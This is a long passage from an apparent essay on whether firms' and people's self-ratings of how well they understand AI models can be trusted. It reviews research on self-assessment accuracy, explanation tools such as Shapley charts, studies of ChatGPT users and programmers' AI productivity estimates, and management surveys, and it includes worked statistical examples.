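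Armstrong and Fukami worry that learners will give themselves high ratings after an entertaining course that taught them little. Similarly, a firm whose chatbot saves its staff hours each week may like the chatbot and so report understanding it well. This stretches a finding about courses to cover companies, but the regulators' question gave firms no way to separate liking a system from feeling that they understood it.

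### Doctors' ratings of their own competence

Doctors' ratings of their own ability often don't match outside measures of it. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an exam, a simulated patient or a review of medical records. The 17 studies good enough to include contained 20 comparisons. In seven of these, doctors who rated themselves higher did better on the outside measure, but in the other 13 the relationship was weak, absent or reversed.

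One study closely resembles asking a bank's risk manager about a model. Fifty Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms used in evidence-based medicine, then explained them to an interviewer who had not seen the ratings. They rarely explained a term as well as they had said they could, and never better.

In another study, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants injected a model of a knee, and the more confident ones tended to do somewhat worse (correlation −0.25). After a course, their confidence matched their skill more closely, but they were still overconfident.

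A small study of 17 British doctors trained in children's palliative care suggests why someone might overlook a whole area of ignorance. Asked what they needed to learn, the doctors named gaps in their biomedical knowledge. Researchers then identified the doctors' eleven most important needs from their diaries. The doctors had missed eight of these, which concerned ethics, coping, communication and teamwork. Analysts at the imaginary bank could similarly admit that they don't know how two inputs interact, but never think to mention that they also don't know what the software does with blanks.

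The evidence on doctors has weaknesses. The studies had between 12 and 414 participants, many used previously untested measures, and Davis and colleagues judged them too different to average. Sorting the results into favourable and unfavourable groups also makes doctors' self-assessments look worse than the correlations do. The unfavourable group included positive correlations of 0.15 and about 0.2, while one study in the favourable group had correlations between 0.29 and 0.50. Davis and colleagues call doctors' ability to assess themselves "limited", and Zell and Krizan call people's insight "moderate", but the correlations they describe are fairly similar.

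### What a correlation of 0.29 means

A correlation of 0.29 means that self-ratings account for about 8% of the variance in test scores (0.29² ≈ 0.084). This makes them nearly useless for judging a single firm. A firm whose self-rating is at the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above average, but its expected test score is only 0.29 standard deviations above average, which is around the 61st percentile.

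Another way to read the number is to ask how often someone with an above-median self-rating also has above-median skill. If the two were unrelated, a quarter of people would be above the median on both. When both measures follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, that quarter grows by arcsin(r)/2π. Only half of all people have an above-median self-rating, so dividing by one half gives

probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

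For r = 0.29, the arcsine is 0.294, and dividing by π gives 0.094. The probability is therefore about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The same formula gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is the more skilled. Applied to averages from Zell and Krizan, it gives these results:

| Ability | Average correlation | Chance that the higher self-rater is more skilled |
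|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal skills, such as reading expressions | 0.09 | 53% |
| Memory | 0.15 | 55% |
| Medical skills | 0.22 | 57% |
| Job skills | 0.26 | 58% |
| Academic ability | 0.33 | 61% |
| Foreign languages | 0.63 | 72% |

Suppose a regulator has self-ratings from 100 firms and time to inspect 50. If it inspects the 50 with the lowest self-ratings, about 30 of them will be in the half that understands its AI systems least, compared with about 25 if it picks at random. Self-ratings cost almost nothing to collect, so they are worth using to find five more weak firms. But the regulator will still miss about 20 weak firms because they rated themselves higher.

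### Allowing for unreliable measures

Part of the reason the correlation is low is that neither self-ratings nor tests are perfectly reliable. The standard correction for this divides the observed figure by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. If the self-rating has a reliability of 0.6 and the test 0.8, an observed 0.29 becomes

0.29 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.29 / 0.69 = 0.42.

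With a correlation of 0.42, the chance that the person who rates themselves higher of two is also more skilled rises from 59% to 64%. Zell and Krizan could compare corrected and uncorrected correlations in ten of their meta-analyses, where correction raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35.

The corrected figure is the right one for a psychologist who wants to know how much insight people have. A regulator, however, has to use the noisy answer it received, so it should correct only for error in the test, which gives 0.29/√0.8, or 0.32. It could get the rest of the improvement only by collecting more answers from each firm and averaging them.

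The result also depends heavily on the reliabilities used in the formula. If the self-rating's reliability were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same observed 0.29 would become 0.59. Researchers often don't know the true reliability. Most of the results that Patzl and colleagues collected came from a single self-rating question, like the one the regulators asked. They had to estimate the reliability of 178 self-ratings because the original studies hadn't reported it.

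### What brings self-ratings closer to scores

People judge their specific abilities better than their general ones. In the seven meta-analyses where Zell and Krizan could compare the two, specific self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with performance, and general ones 0.18. Someone asked whether they are athletic can think of the sports they are good at, which is harder to do when the question is how well they shoot free throws. "Understanding of AI" is also general, so a firm rating itself on it can think of the systems it knows best.

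Narrower questions don't always make self-ratings more accurate, however. In one of the studies Davis and colleagues reviewed, 12 trainee doctors largely agreed with observers about their overall handling of a patient with possible dementia, but not about any of 17 specific actions. Patzl and colleagues found that people estimated their general intelligence slightly better than their spatial ability (0.31 against 0.25). They estimated their numerical ability best (0.43), perhaps because they had years of arithmetic marked at school.

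Feedback probably explains much of the difference between subjects. People speaking a foreign language soon find out when nobody understands them, but someone who wrongly thinks a colleague is lying may never find out. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers more than 68,500 people, reports a correlation of 0.47 between self-ratings and language test scores. This is high for the field, though well below the 0.63 that Zell and Krizan took from an earlier review. Training and the criteria people received for rating themselves both affected the correlation. Armstrong and Fukami report that learners rated their knowledge most accurately when they practised rating themselves and were told how accurate they had been.

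A bank that uses a model to decide on loans finds out when an applicant it approved fails to repay, but usually doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Its staff could get better at judging the model's mistaken approvals while learning nothing about its mistaken refusals.

People also rate themselves somewhat more accurately on familiar tasks than unfamiliar ones (0.32 against 0.26) and on simple tasks than complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). Zell and Krizan base each of these comparisons on only two meta-analyses and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Self-ratings made after taking the test were barely more accurate than those made before it (0.29 against 0.27). This seems to conflict with the idea that a failed attempt gives people insight. Trying to explain how a zipper works does lower people's ratings of their own understanding, but if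 everyone's ratings fall by a similar amount, they don't match test scores any more closely.

Self-ratings may also match test scores better when people compare themselves with others. *How smart do you think you are?*, an earlier meta-analysis of self-estimated intelligence, found higher correlations when people compared themselves with a clearly specified group. Patzl and colleagues found the same pattern at first, with correlations of about 0.35 for comparative scales and 0.25 for absolute ones, but the pattern disappeared once they allowed for other differences between the studies.

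Mabe and West found that self-ratings were more accurate when people expected someone to check them against a test, had rated themselves before, or answered anonymously. *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* reports a workplace trial of the conditions they recommended. Workers did not rate themselves too leniently, and their ratings agreed with their supervisors'. Some of that agreement may have come from a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every rating.

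Expecting to be checked can also reduce boasting. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues had people grade their own essays, and those who expected to justify their grades were less generous to themselves. Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since a good writer might mark themselves down as much as a bad one. Firms that answer anonymously also have less reason to impress, but a regulator can't easily combine anonymity with an expected check, because it wouldn't know which firm to test.

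### From ranking firms to counting them

A correlation between self-ratings and true scores does not show whether people overrate or underrate themselves, as Zell and Krizan warn about their own average. If every firm in a survey rated itself exactly two points too high, the correlation would still be perfect. A correlation is also not enough to check the regulators' 34%, which is the share of firms claiming complete understanding. That requires knowing what share of the firms that fully understand their AI say so, and what share of the others say so too.

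Nobody has measured how often firms that fully understand their AI say so, or how often other firms make the same claim, but an invented example shows how much these rates matter. Suppose 90% of firms that fully understand their AI claim to, and 25% of the others do too. If p is the share that fully understand, the share claiming to is 0.9p + 0.25(1 − p). If 34% of all firms make the claim, then 0.65p = 0.09, so p is about 0.14. Out of 100 firms, about 14 fully understand their AI, and 12 or 13 of them say so. Of the other 86, 21 or 22 make the same claim. Nearly two-thirds of the claims are therefore false, even though three-quarters of the firms that lack full understanding admit it.

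In general, if R is the share of all firms making the claim, t the share of firms with full understanding that make it, and f the share of the others that make it,

p = (R − f) / (t − f).

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With R fixed at 34%, it gives very different answers for different values of t and f:

| Firms with full understanding that say so (t) | Other firms that say so (f) | True share with full understanding (p) | Share of claims that are true |
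|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 34% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% | 79% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| 90% | 25% | 14% | 37% |
| 90% | 30% | 7% | 18% |
| 60% | 25% | 26% | 45% |
| 60% | 5% | 53% | 93% |

The last row describes a cautious industry, where many firms that fully understand their AI don't say so, and the survey figure is too low. A regulator can't tell from the 34% alone whether it is looking at that industry or one in which only 7% of firms understand their AI. Around the original example, each extra percentage point in the rate of false claims lowers the estimated true share by about 1.3 points, while an extra point in the rate of correct claims lowers it by only 0.2. A regulator with a small research budget would therefore learn most by testing firms that don't fully understand their AI, to see how many say they do. It can't identify those firms from the survey, so it would have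 to test a random selection.

The formula also magnifies sampling error. If the 100 or so firms that answered were a random sample, the 34% would have a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Dividing by 0.65 increases that to 14 points, so even if the 90% and the 25% were exactly right, the true share could lie anywhere between zero and 28%. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. If false claims rose from 25% to 35% because boards had started to boast about AI, the survey figure would rise from 34% to 43% even if no firm understood its systems any better.

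The 90% and 25% figures are less pessimistic than they may look, because they imply a correlation of 0.47 between claiming full understanding and having it, well above the usual 0.29. With a correlation of 0.29, many claims would be false even if the total were exactly right. If 34% of firms fully understood their AI and 34% said they did, only 53% of the firms making the claim would be right. An equal number of firms that understood their AI but didn't say so would offset the false claims in the total. A supervisor who trusted each firm's answer would be wrong about nearly a third of all firms.

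### Whether the least skilled overrate themselves most

Many people would explain the false claims with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that the least competent people overrate themselves most. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell students on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them how they had done compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Students in the top quarter tended to place themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that the lack of skill that makes people perform poorly also keeps them from noticing it, so someone who can't write a grammatical sentence also can't tell that a sentence is ungrammatical.

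Krueger and Mueller objected in 2002 that two simpler causes could produce this pattern. One is regression to the mean, where people with extreme test scores tend to have less extreme self-ratings. The other is that most people think they are better than average, whatever their skill.

A calculation shows how much these causes can explain. Suppose everyone judges themselves equally badly, with a correlation of 0.29 between self-rating and score. Suppose also that the average person claims to be at the 65th percentile, and that the standard deviation of these claims is 20 points. People in the bottom quarter have scores about 1.27 standard deviations below average, so their claims average about 7 points (0.29 × 1.27 × 20) below 65. They place themselves at the 58th percentile when they are really at about the 12th. People in the top quarter place themselves at the 72nd when they are at about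 the 88th. The bottom group overestimates itself by about 46 points and the top group underestimates itself by about 16, even though neither group has less insight than the other.

Under the same model, the pattern should reverse on very hard tasks, where most people think they did badly. If people placed themselves at the 40th percentile on average, the bottom quarter would place themselves at the 33rd and the top quarter at the 47th, so the best performers would be the most mistaken. Burson, Larrick and Klayman found such a reversal in 2006 when they gave people difficult tasks.

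Kruger and Dunning had some evidence that statistics alone can't explain. In one of their 1999 experiments, they taught some students logic after a logic test. The weakest of these students then judged their earlier performance more accurately, while untrained students did not. Regression to the mean would have affected both groups. In 2008, Ehrlinger and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, adjusted for the unreliability of the tests and found that poor performers still overrated themselves considerably. Offering them money for accurate answers didn't stop them from doing so. The adjustment only partly answers the statistical objection, because even a perfectly reliable test would produce the same pattern if people at every level of skill had weak insight into their own ability.

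A better test is whether less skilled people make larger errors than their scores and the general tendency to overrate oneself would predict. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski found little sign of this among 929 people who had estimated their own intelligence. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths found more support in 2021, in two experiments where thousands of participants took grammar or logic tests. Their results best fitted a model in which poor performers were worse at telling whether each answer was right. The two findings may be compatible, since estimating one's general intelligence doesn't require checking particular answers. A real but modest effect on some tasks would account for most of this evidence, with regression to the mean and general overconfidence making the effect look larger.

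Davis and colleagues also report that, in several studies of doctors, the weakest performers judged themselves least accurately. Those findings are open to the same statistical objection.

In nearly all this research, self-ratings and test scores are positively correlated, so a firm that claims complete understanding is somewhat more likely to have it than a firm that doesn't. Kruger and Dunning's weakest students overrated themselves the most, but they did not rate themselves higher than the strongest students rated themselves.

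## What people who work with AI think they know and what they can predict

A few researchers have asked people how well they understand a particular AI model, then had them predict its output or look for faults in it. The participants ranged from students to professional data scientists, and many used the same explanation tools that banks use.

### How a correct explanation can mislead

Shapley values account exactly for a model's prediction about one applicant by splitting it among the model's inputs. Working out how the model treats applicants in general requires combining many such explanations, which is hard when the effect of one input depends on another.

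Suppose a lender's model uses only whether applicants are self-employed and whether they live in the country or in a town. It predicts a 68% risk of default for self-employed people in the country and 20% for everyone else. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average prediction is (68 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 32%. Every explanation starts from this average and shows how the facts about one applicant raise or lower the prediction.

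The prediction for a self-employed applicant in the country rises from 32% to 68%. Knowing only that the applicant is self-employed, or only that they live in the country, would raise it to 44%, halfway between 20% and 68%. The first fact considered therefore adds 12 points and the second adds 24. Averaged over both orders, each fact adds 18 points.

For a self-employed applicant in a town, the prediction falls from 32% to 20%. Self-employment adds 12 points if it comes before the address and nothing if it comes after, an average of +6. The town address subtracts 24 points if it comes after self-employment and 12 if it comes before, an average of −18.

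Both sets of numbers are correct, but a loan officer could easily misread them. An officer who saw only the applicant from the country might conclude that self-employment adds 18 points to anyone's risk, or 6 points if they saw only the applicant from the town. But this model predicts 20% for everyone in a town, self-employed or not.

### Taking a test and seeing the score

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues examined what people without technical training learn from explanations like these. Participants played private lenders on an imaginary website, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, in which each cell was shaded red if its fact raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. They could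 also call up new requests or invent their own and see what the model predicted.

The researchers ran the study online with 107 people who had at least an undergraduate degree. They also ran it by video call with 40 people from a university mailing list, whom a moderator supervised. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the model's inputs, a 4 meant they knew which inputs mattered more, and a 7 meant they knew the effect of each value and how the inputs interacted.

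The online group began by studying the predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the shaded table, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, and answered eight questions. Six were forward simulations, in which participants chose which of five ranges contained the model's prediction for an applicant. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants the model rated riskiest or safest. At the end, participants saw their answers next to the model's, with a total score.

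| Average self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Online, 107 people | Supervised, 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing their own explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their score | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Participants in the online study got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right. Guessing would have got just under 1.9 right (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3), so studying the model gave them less than one extra correct answer on average. The supervised group did slightly better, averaging 2.85.

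Taking the test did not correct people's view of their own understanding. The online group got about two-thirds of the answers wrong but was as confident afterwards as before, and the supervised group's average rating rose slightly. During the test, participants were not told when they had picked the wrong range for an applicant. After seeing the correct answers, 67% of the online group lowered their ratings, compared with 19% after the test itself.

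Writing an explanation clearly lowered self-ratings only in the supervised study, where 48% of participants rated themselves lower afterwards. Chromik and colleagues think effort explains the difference. The supervised participants spent nearly 11 minutes writing, compared with fewer than 7 for the online participants, and had already spent more than twice as long exploring the table. But they also came from a different population and had a moderator present, so effort may not be the whole explanation. If effort does matter, a manager who quickly writes a paragraph about a model for a compliance form will probably learn little about the gaps in their knowledge.

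Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest where the false confidence came from. All six noticed that the inputs interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. To remember what they saw, some made up simple rules, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, and overlooked other relevant inputs.

The test results look worse than they are because a near miss counted as a wrong answer. The online group's answers were on average 1.22 ranges away from the right one, compared with 1.7 for guesses. Also, people who rated their understanding at 4 were claiming only to know which inputs mattered most, and they could know that and still fail to predict particular cases. The study doesn't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions, since everyone saw the explanations before the test. It does show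 that people felt they understood the model better after seeing the explanations, and that most became less confident of their understanding when they saw their results.

### What students think they know about ChatGPT

A chatbot is much harder to explain than a loan model with seven inputs, yet students in one survey rated their understanding of ChatGPT at 4.17 out of 7 on average. In spring 2023, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 170 high-school and university students how well they understood how ChatGPT works. None were majoring in computer science.

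Eighty of the students then explained, step by step, how ChatGPT produces its answers, while the other 90 read a university's warning against handing in text written by AI. Explaining lowered students' ratings of their own understanding, as it does when people explain how zippers work. Reading the warning raised students' ratings, which the researchers had not expected. The warning mentioned that ChatGPT's text could be based on unreliable or invented sources, so students may have felt they had learned something about how it works. But the warning was mainly about cheating and getting caught, and did not explain what happens inside a language model.

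Organisations send their staff similar messages in AI policies, and employees who have just read one may feel better informed about the AI itself. They may also give a higher rating when asked how well their firm understands its systems. This extrapolates from students to employees, but a regulator could check it by surveying half of a sample of employees before their annual AI training and the other half after it.

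Elsayed and Verheyen didn't test what the students knew, so they can't say whether the ratings became more accurate. They also excluded students who wrote nothing or gave a nonsense explanation. Only students in the explaining group could be excluded for this reason, and they may have had the most to learn from trying to explain.

Students who thought they understood ChatGPT better were also more willing to submit its text as their own (correlation 0.40), but lowering their confidence in that understanding did not change their willingness. An executive who comes to doubt their understanding of a chatbot may likewise keep using it as before.

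People may also use chatbots to learn about their employer's AI systems. *Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment in which 102 students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote explanations and rated them. Before predicting, some had obtained information from a customised version of ChatGPT, some had read the same texts directly, and some had received nothing. The students who used the chatbot had the widest gap between predictions and later self-ratings, and they explained the answers less accurately than those who had read the texts. The questions were not about AI, but the result is a reason for caution if a bank's staff ask a chatbot to explain a credit model's documentation instead of reading it.

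### Data scientists and their charts

Data scientists should do better than students or crowd workers, since they build models for a living. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had added faults to the data like those that data scientists told them they met at work. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing entries. The model therefore treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

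This fault closely resembles the one at the imaginary bank, whose software turned blanks into zeros. Each data scientist had charts from one of two tools. One tool showed Shapley values, and the other showed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input, so each effect can be drawn as a curve. The charts showed the spike at age 38, but only four of the 11 questioned it. One data scientist wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

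On average, the data scientists identified 2.5 of the six issues the researchers had prepared. The marking was generous, because expressing confusion or suspicion, or calling for more testing, counted as a success. Ten of the 11 realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present day, but only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three different names. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

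People can be confident that they have read a chart correctly without claiming to have found every fault in the data. But when the researchers surveyed 197 other people with machine-learning experience, few could explain what the charts showed. Only 5.6% accurately described the scale on the chart explaining a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for the chart ranking the inputs. About two-thirds still leaned towards thinking the model was ready for use.

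The survey also produced a result in favour of self-ratings. People who were more confident that they understood the charts answered more of the multiple-choice questions about them correctly. The correlation was 0.49, above the 0.29 typical of research on self-ratings. But they rated their understanding of a chart in front of them, just after answering questions about it, which is a much narrower judgement than how well a firm understands its AI.

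A later experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), *Interpretability Gone Bad*, found the opposite. They gave 119 machine-learning practitioners a similar task with the same fault in the ages. One group used an ordinary programming environment with no built-in explanation tool. The other four groups each used a different explanation tool, two with fixed charts and two with interactive dashboards. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

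The group without a tool scored 59%, and the groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. Two of the five possible answers to each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. Practitioners with professional explanation tools therefore did hardly better than chance, though the comparison is imperfect because the researchers had designed some of the wrong answers to be tempting.

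Time probably accounts for much of the difference. People without a tool spent about 20 minutes on the questions, reading documentation and writing code, while those with tools took three to five minutes. Kaur and colleagues argue that people using the fixed charts stopped looking because they felt they had understood enough, and that the dashboards were so tiring to use that people resorted to guessing. However, the group without a tool often opened hints that linked to ways of explaining the model. The experiment therefore suggests that people learn more when they have to work for an explanation, not that they are better off without one. Participants also received the same $25 whatever their score, so they may have had less reason to be careful than a bank's model validator, who has to defend the findings afterwards.

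In the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to score lower (correlation −0.25), while those who correctly suspected errors in the data tended to score higher (0.30). The formula for comparing two people implies that the more confident of a random pair would be the more accurate about 66% of the time in the 2020 survey, but about 42% in the 2024 experiment.

The two correlations may conflict partly because each pools people who used different tools. In 2020, those who saw the additive model's charts were more confident and more accurate than those who saw Shapley charts, which pushes the overall correlation up. In 2024, those without a tool were less confident but more accurate, which pushes it down. This could happen even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy among people using the same tool. Firms that answer a regulator's survey also use different tools,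 so the most confident answers may come from those with the most polished dashboards.

It is unclear how much experience helps. In the 2020 survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience with explanation tools made people somewhat less likely to choose the answer that merely looked right on the chart, but the researchers found no sign that experience stopped people from settling for a quick answer.

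These results affect how to read the British figures, because many banks use the same methods. In both studies, the Shapley charts explained a gradient-boosting model, like the one at the imaginary bank. A bank that lists its explanation tools has not shown that it understands its models, because trained people can use such tools for an afternoon without noticing a plainly visible fault.

### Predicting a model without noticing its mistakes

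*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a simpler model solves the problem by letting people see exactly how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, some participants saw a model that predicted apartment prices from two features, and others saw one that used eight. Some could see the amounts the model used, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Another group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from what people could see. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model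 would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see how the two-feature model worked predicted its output best. But transparency alone was not enough, because people who could see how the eight-feature model worked found it harder to predict than the other groups did. Bank models with dozens of inputs are even more complicated.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model counted every bathroom at full value, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the amounts stayed closer to the model's price than those who could not, even though they should have been well placed to notice why it was so high. A second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new participants, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not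 differ significantly in how closely they followed the model in either experiment.

People can therefore predict a model's behaviour well and still miss its mistakes, like the imaginary bank's risk manager. If a regulator tested managers only on prediction, some who would miss serious errors might pass.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the people who could see the model's workings had too much to look at and overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Two further experiments supported this explanation. When people estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model, those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. The imaginary bank's underwriters could likewise judge some applications before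 seeing the model's score, and its software could flag anyone without a payment history. The flag would help only if someone had already thought of that group, while an underwriter's own judgement might reveal a problem that nobody had anticipated.

The participants in these experiments were not professionals and had little at stake. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's workings were slightly more confident in its predictions than those who saw only the eight-feature model's output, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment did not reproduce this difference. The evidence that transparency made the model's mistakes harder to notice is stronger than the evidence that it made people overconfident.

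### Judging what AI does for one's own work

Governments and firms also ask people how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' judgements of AI's effect on their own work with measured times. The trial, by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did not test how well the programmers understood the AI. Someone who knows thoroughly how a coding assistant behaves can still misjudge how much time it saves.

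The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When the programmers used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After finishing all the tasks, they believed AI had cut the time to 80 minutes. The measured time was 119 minutes. Experts who read a description of the trial made larger errors, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine-learning experts 62.

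Doing the work barely changed the programmers' minds, much as taking the test barely changed the minds of Chromik and colleagues' participants. A programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and so never sees the comparison that would reveal the mistake. The measured times were the programmers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task, so their fairly specific records contradicted their general impression. The researchers also had screen recordings and examined 143 hours of them in detail.

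METR (2025) was more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows programmers down. Later results support its caution about the slowdown. In February, METR (2026) published figures from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included 57 programmers. For the ten who had taken part in the original trial, AI now appeared to cut the time taken by 18%, though the margin of error ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

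METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason, probably the ones where AI would have helped most. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

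If the 18% estimate is roughly right, the belief that AI saves about 20% went from badly wrong to nearly right within a year. The tools improved, so this could have happened without the programmers getting any better at judging AI. An organisation's statements about its AI can likewise become true or false without any change in how well its staff understand it.

People's claims have meanwhile grown larger. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how AI changed the value of what they produced, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra jobs that are quick but not very important, such as building an attractive dashboard.

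The survey had no measured times to compare with the answers, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans towards thinking that this made their estimates more accurate. But it acknowledges that they may have overcorrected, or that AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

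## From one person's answer to an organisation's official answer

The people in those experiments spoke for themselves. When a regulator asks a bank about its AI, the person who answers has to speak for thousands of colleagues. That person may know little about what those colleagues know, and may have good reasons to write an answer without quite believing it.

### Who answers for the firm

Researchers use the term "key informant" for the one person who answers a survey on behalf of an organisation. A finance director can report last year's turnover reliably because accountants have already calculated it. A bank has no such figure for how well it understands its AI, so the informant has to make a judgement, partly about what other people know.

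Officials can easily mistake a count of firms for a count of managers. In October 2025 Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank of England, told MPs that "only 34% of management" felt they fully understood the models they used, according to the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025). The 34% came from the 2024 survey, which counted firms. A bank with 200 managers that answered "complete understanding" counted once, whether all 200 would have agreed or only the person who filled in the form.

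In surveys about AI, the informant is often very senior. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers, and they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The researchers chose senior people because such people should have the best view of how AI will affect their own firms. That reasoning is fair for questions about budgets and hiring, which executives decide, but weaker for questions about how a particular model behaves.

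People at different levels of an organisation also give different answers. Those executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees, surveyed only in the United States, expected a rise of 0.5%. Even estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on who runs the survey and who answers it, and Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates differ more than tenfold.

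### Scoring firms from what managers describe

The World Management Survey is an unusually good source for comparing people's ratings of their own organisation with an outsider's. Economists and the consulting firm McKinsey developed it in the early 2000s to measure how well factories were run. The survey isn't about AI, but the managers who took part also had to sum up a complicated organisation in a single number.

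*Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) describes the method. Business students telephoned plant managers, who were senior enough to see the whole factory but still close to its daily work. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes and covered 18 practices, such as how the factory monitored production, set targets and promoted people.

The interviewers asked open questions. On monitoring, they began with "Tell me how you monitor your production process". They then asked what measures the manager used, and what a visitor walking around the factory could tell about each person's performance. They kept asking for examples until they could score the practice from 1 to 5. A factory got a 1 for performance tracking if it tracked haphazardly, with measures that didn't directly show whether the business was meeting its goals. It got a 5 if it tracked performance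 continuously and kept all its staff informed. The firm's management score was the average of the 18 scores.

The interviews were double-blind. Managers didn't know they were being scored, so they couldn't tailor their answers to the scoring. Interviewers knew only each firm's name, telephone number and industry, and they had rarely heard of these medium-sized firms, so a reputation for success was unlikely to sway them. The researchers took profit and productivity figures from published accounts rather than from the managers. About half the organisations they approached took part, and successful ones were no more likely to do so than failing ones.

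The scores still depended on what managers told the interviewers, who did not inspect the factories. But the manager supplied only the description, and someone else judged how good it was. Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021) argue in *World Management Survey at 18* that this reduces several problems with self-ratings, including the effects of managers' moods and their different interpretations of the questions.

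To check the scores, a second person silently listened to almost three-quarters of the interviews and scored them independently. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.887. At 222 firms, a different student also interviewed a different plant manager, and the correlation between the scores from the two interviews was only 0.51. Some of that disagreement reflected real differences between plants in the same firm. Still, a firm's score depended much more on which manager the researchers reached than on who scored the conversation.

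### What the managers thought of their own firms

*Management Practice & Productivity* (Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues, 2007) covers more than 4,000 manufacturing operations in Europe, the United States and Asia. At the end of each interview, the manager rated the firm's overall management from 1 to 5, leaving out their own performance to avoid false modesty. These ratings were "not well-correlated" with either the interview scores or the firm's business results. This was true in every region, and in both well-managed and badly managed firms.

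Later accounts are blunter. McKinsey's *Why management matters for productivity* reports "virtually no correlation". An article by the survey's researchers, which the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reprinted, calls the correlation "zero" and adds that most managers were very optimistic. By then the interviewers were using a scale from 1 to 10, and the extra points had not strengthened the correlation.

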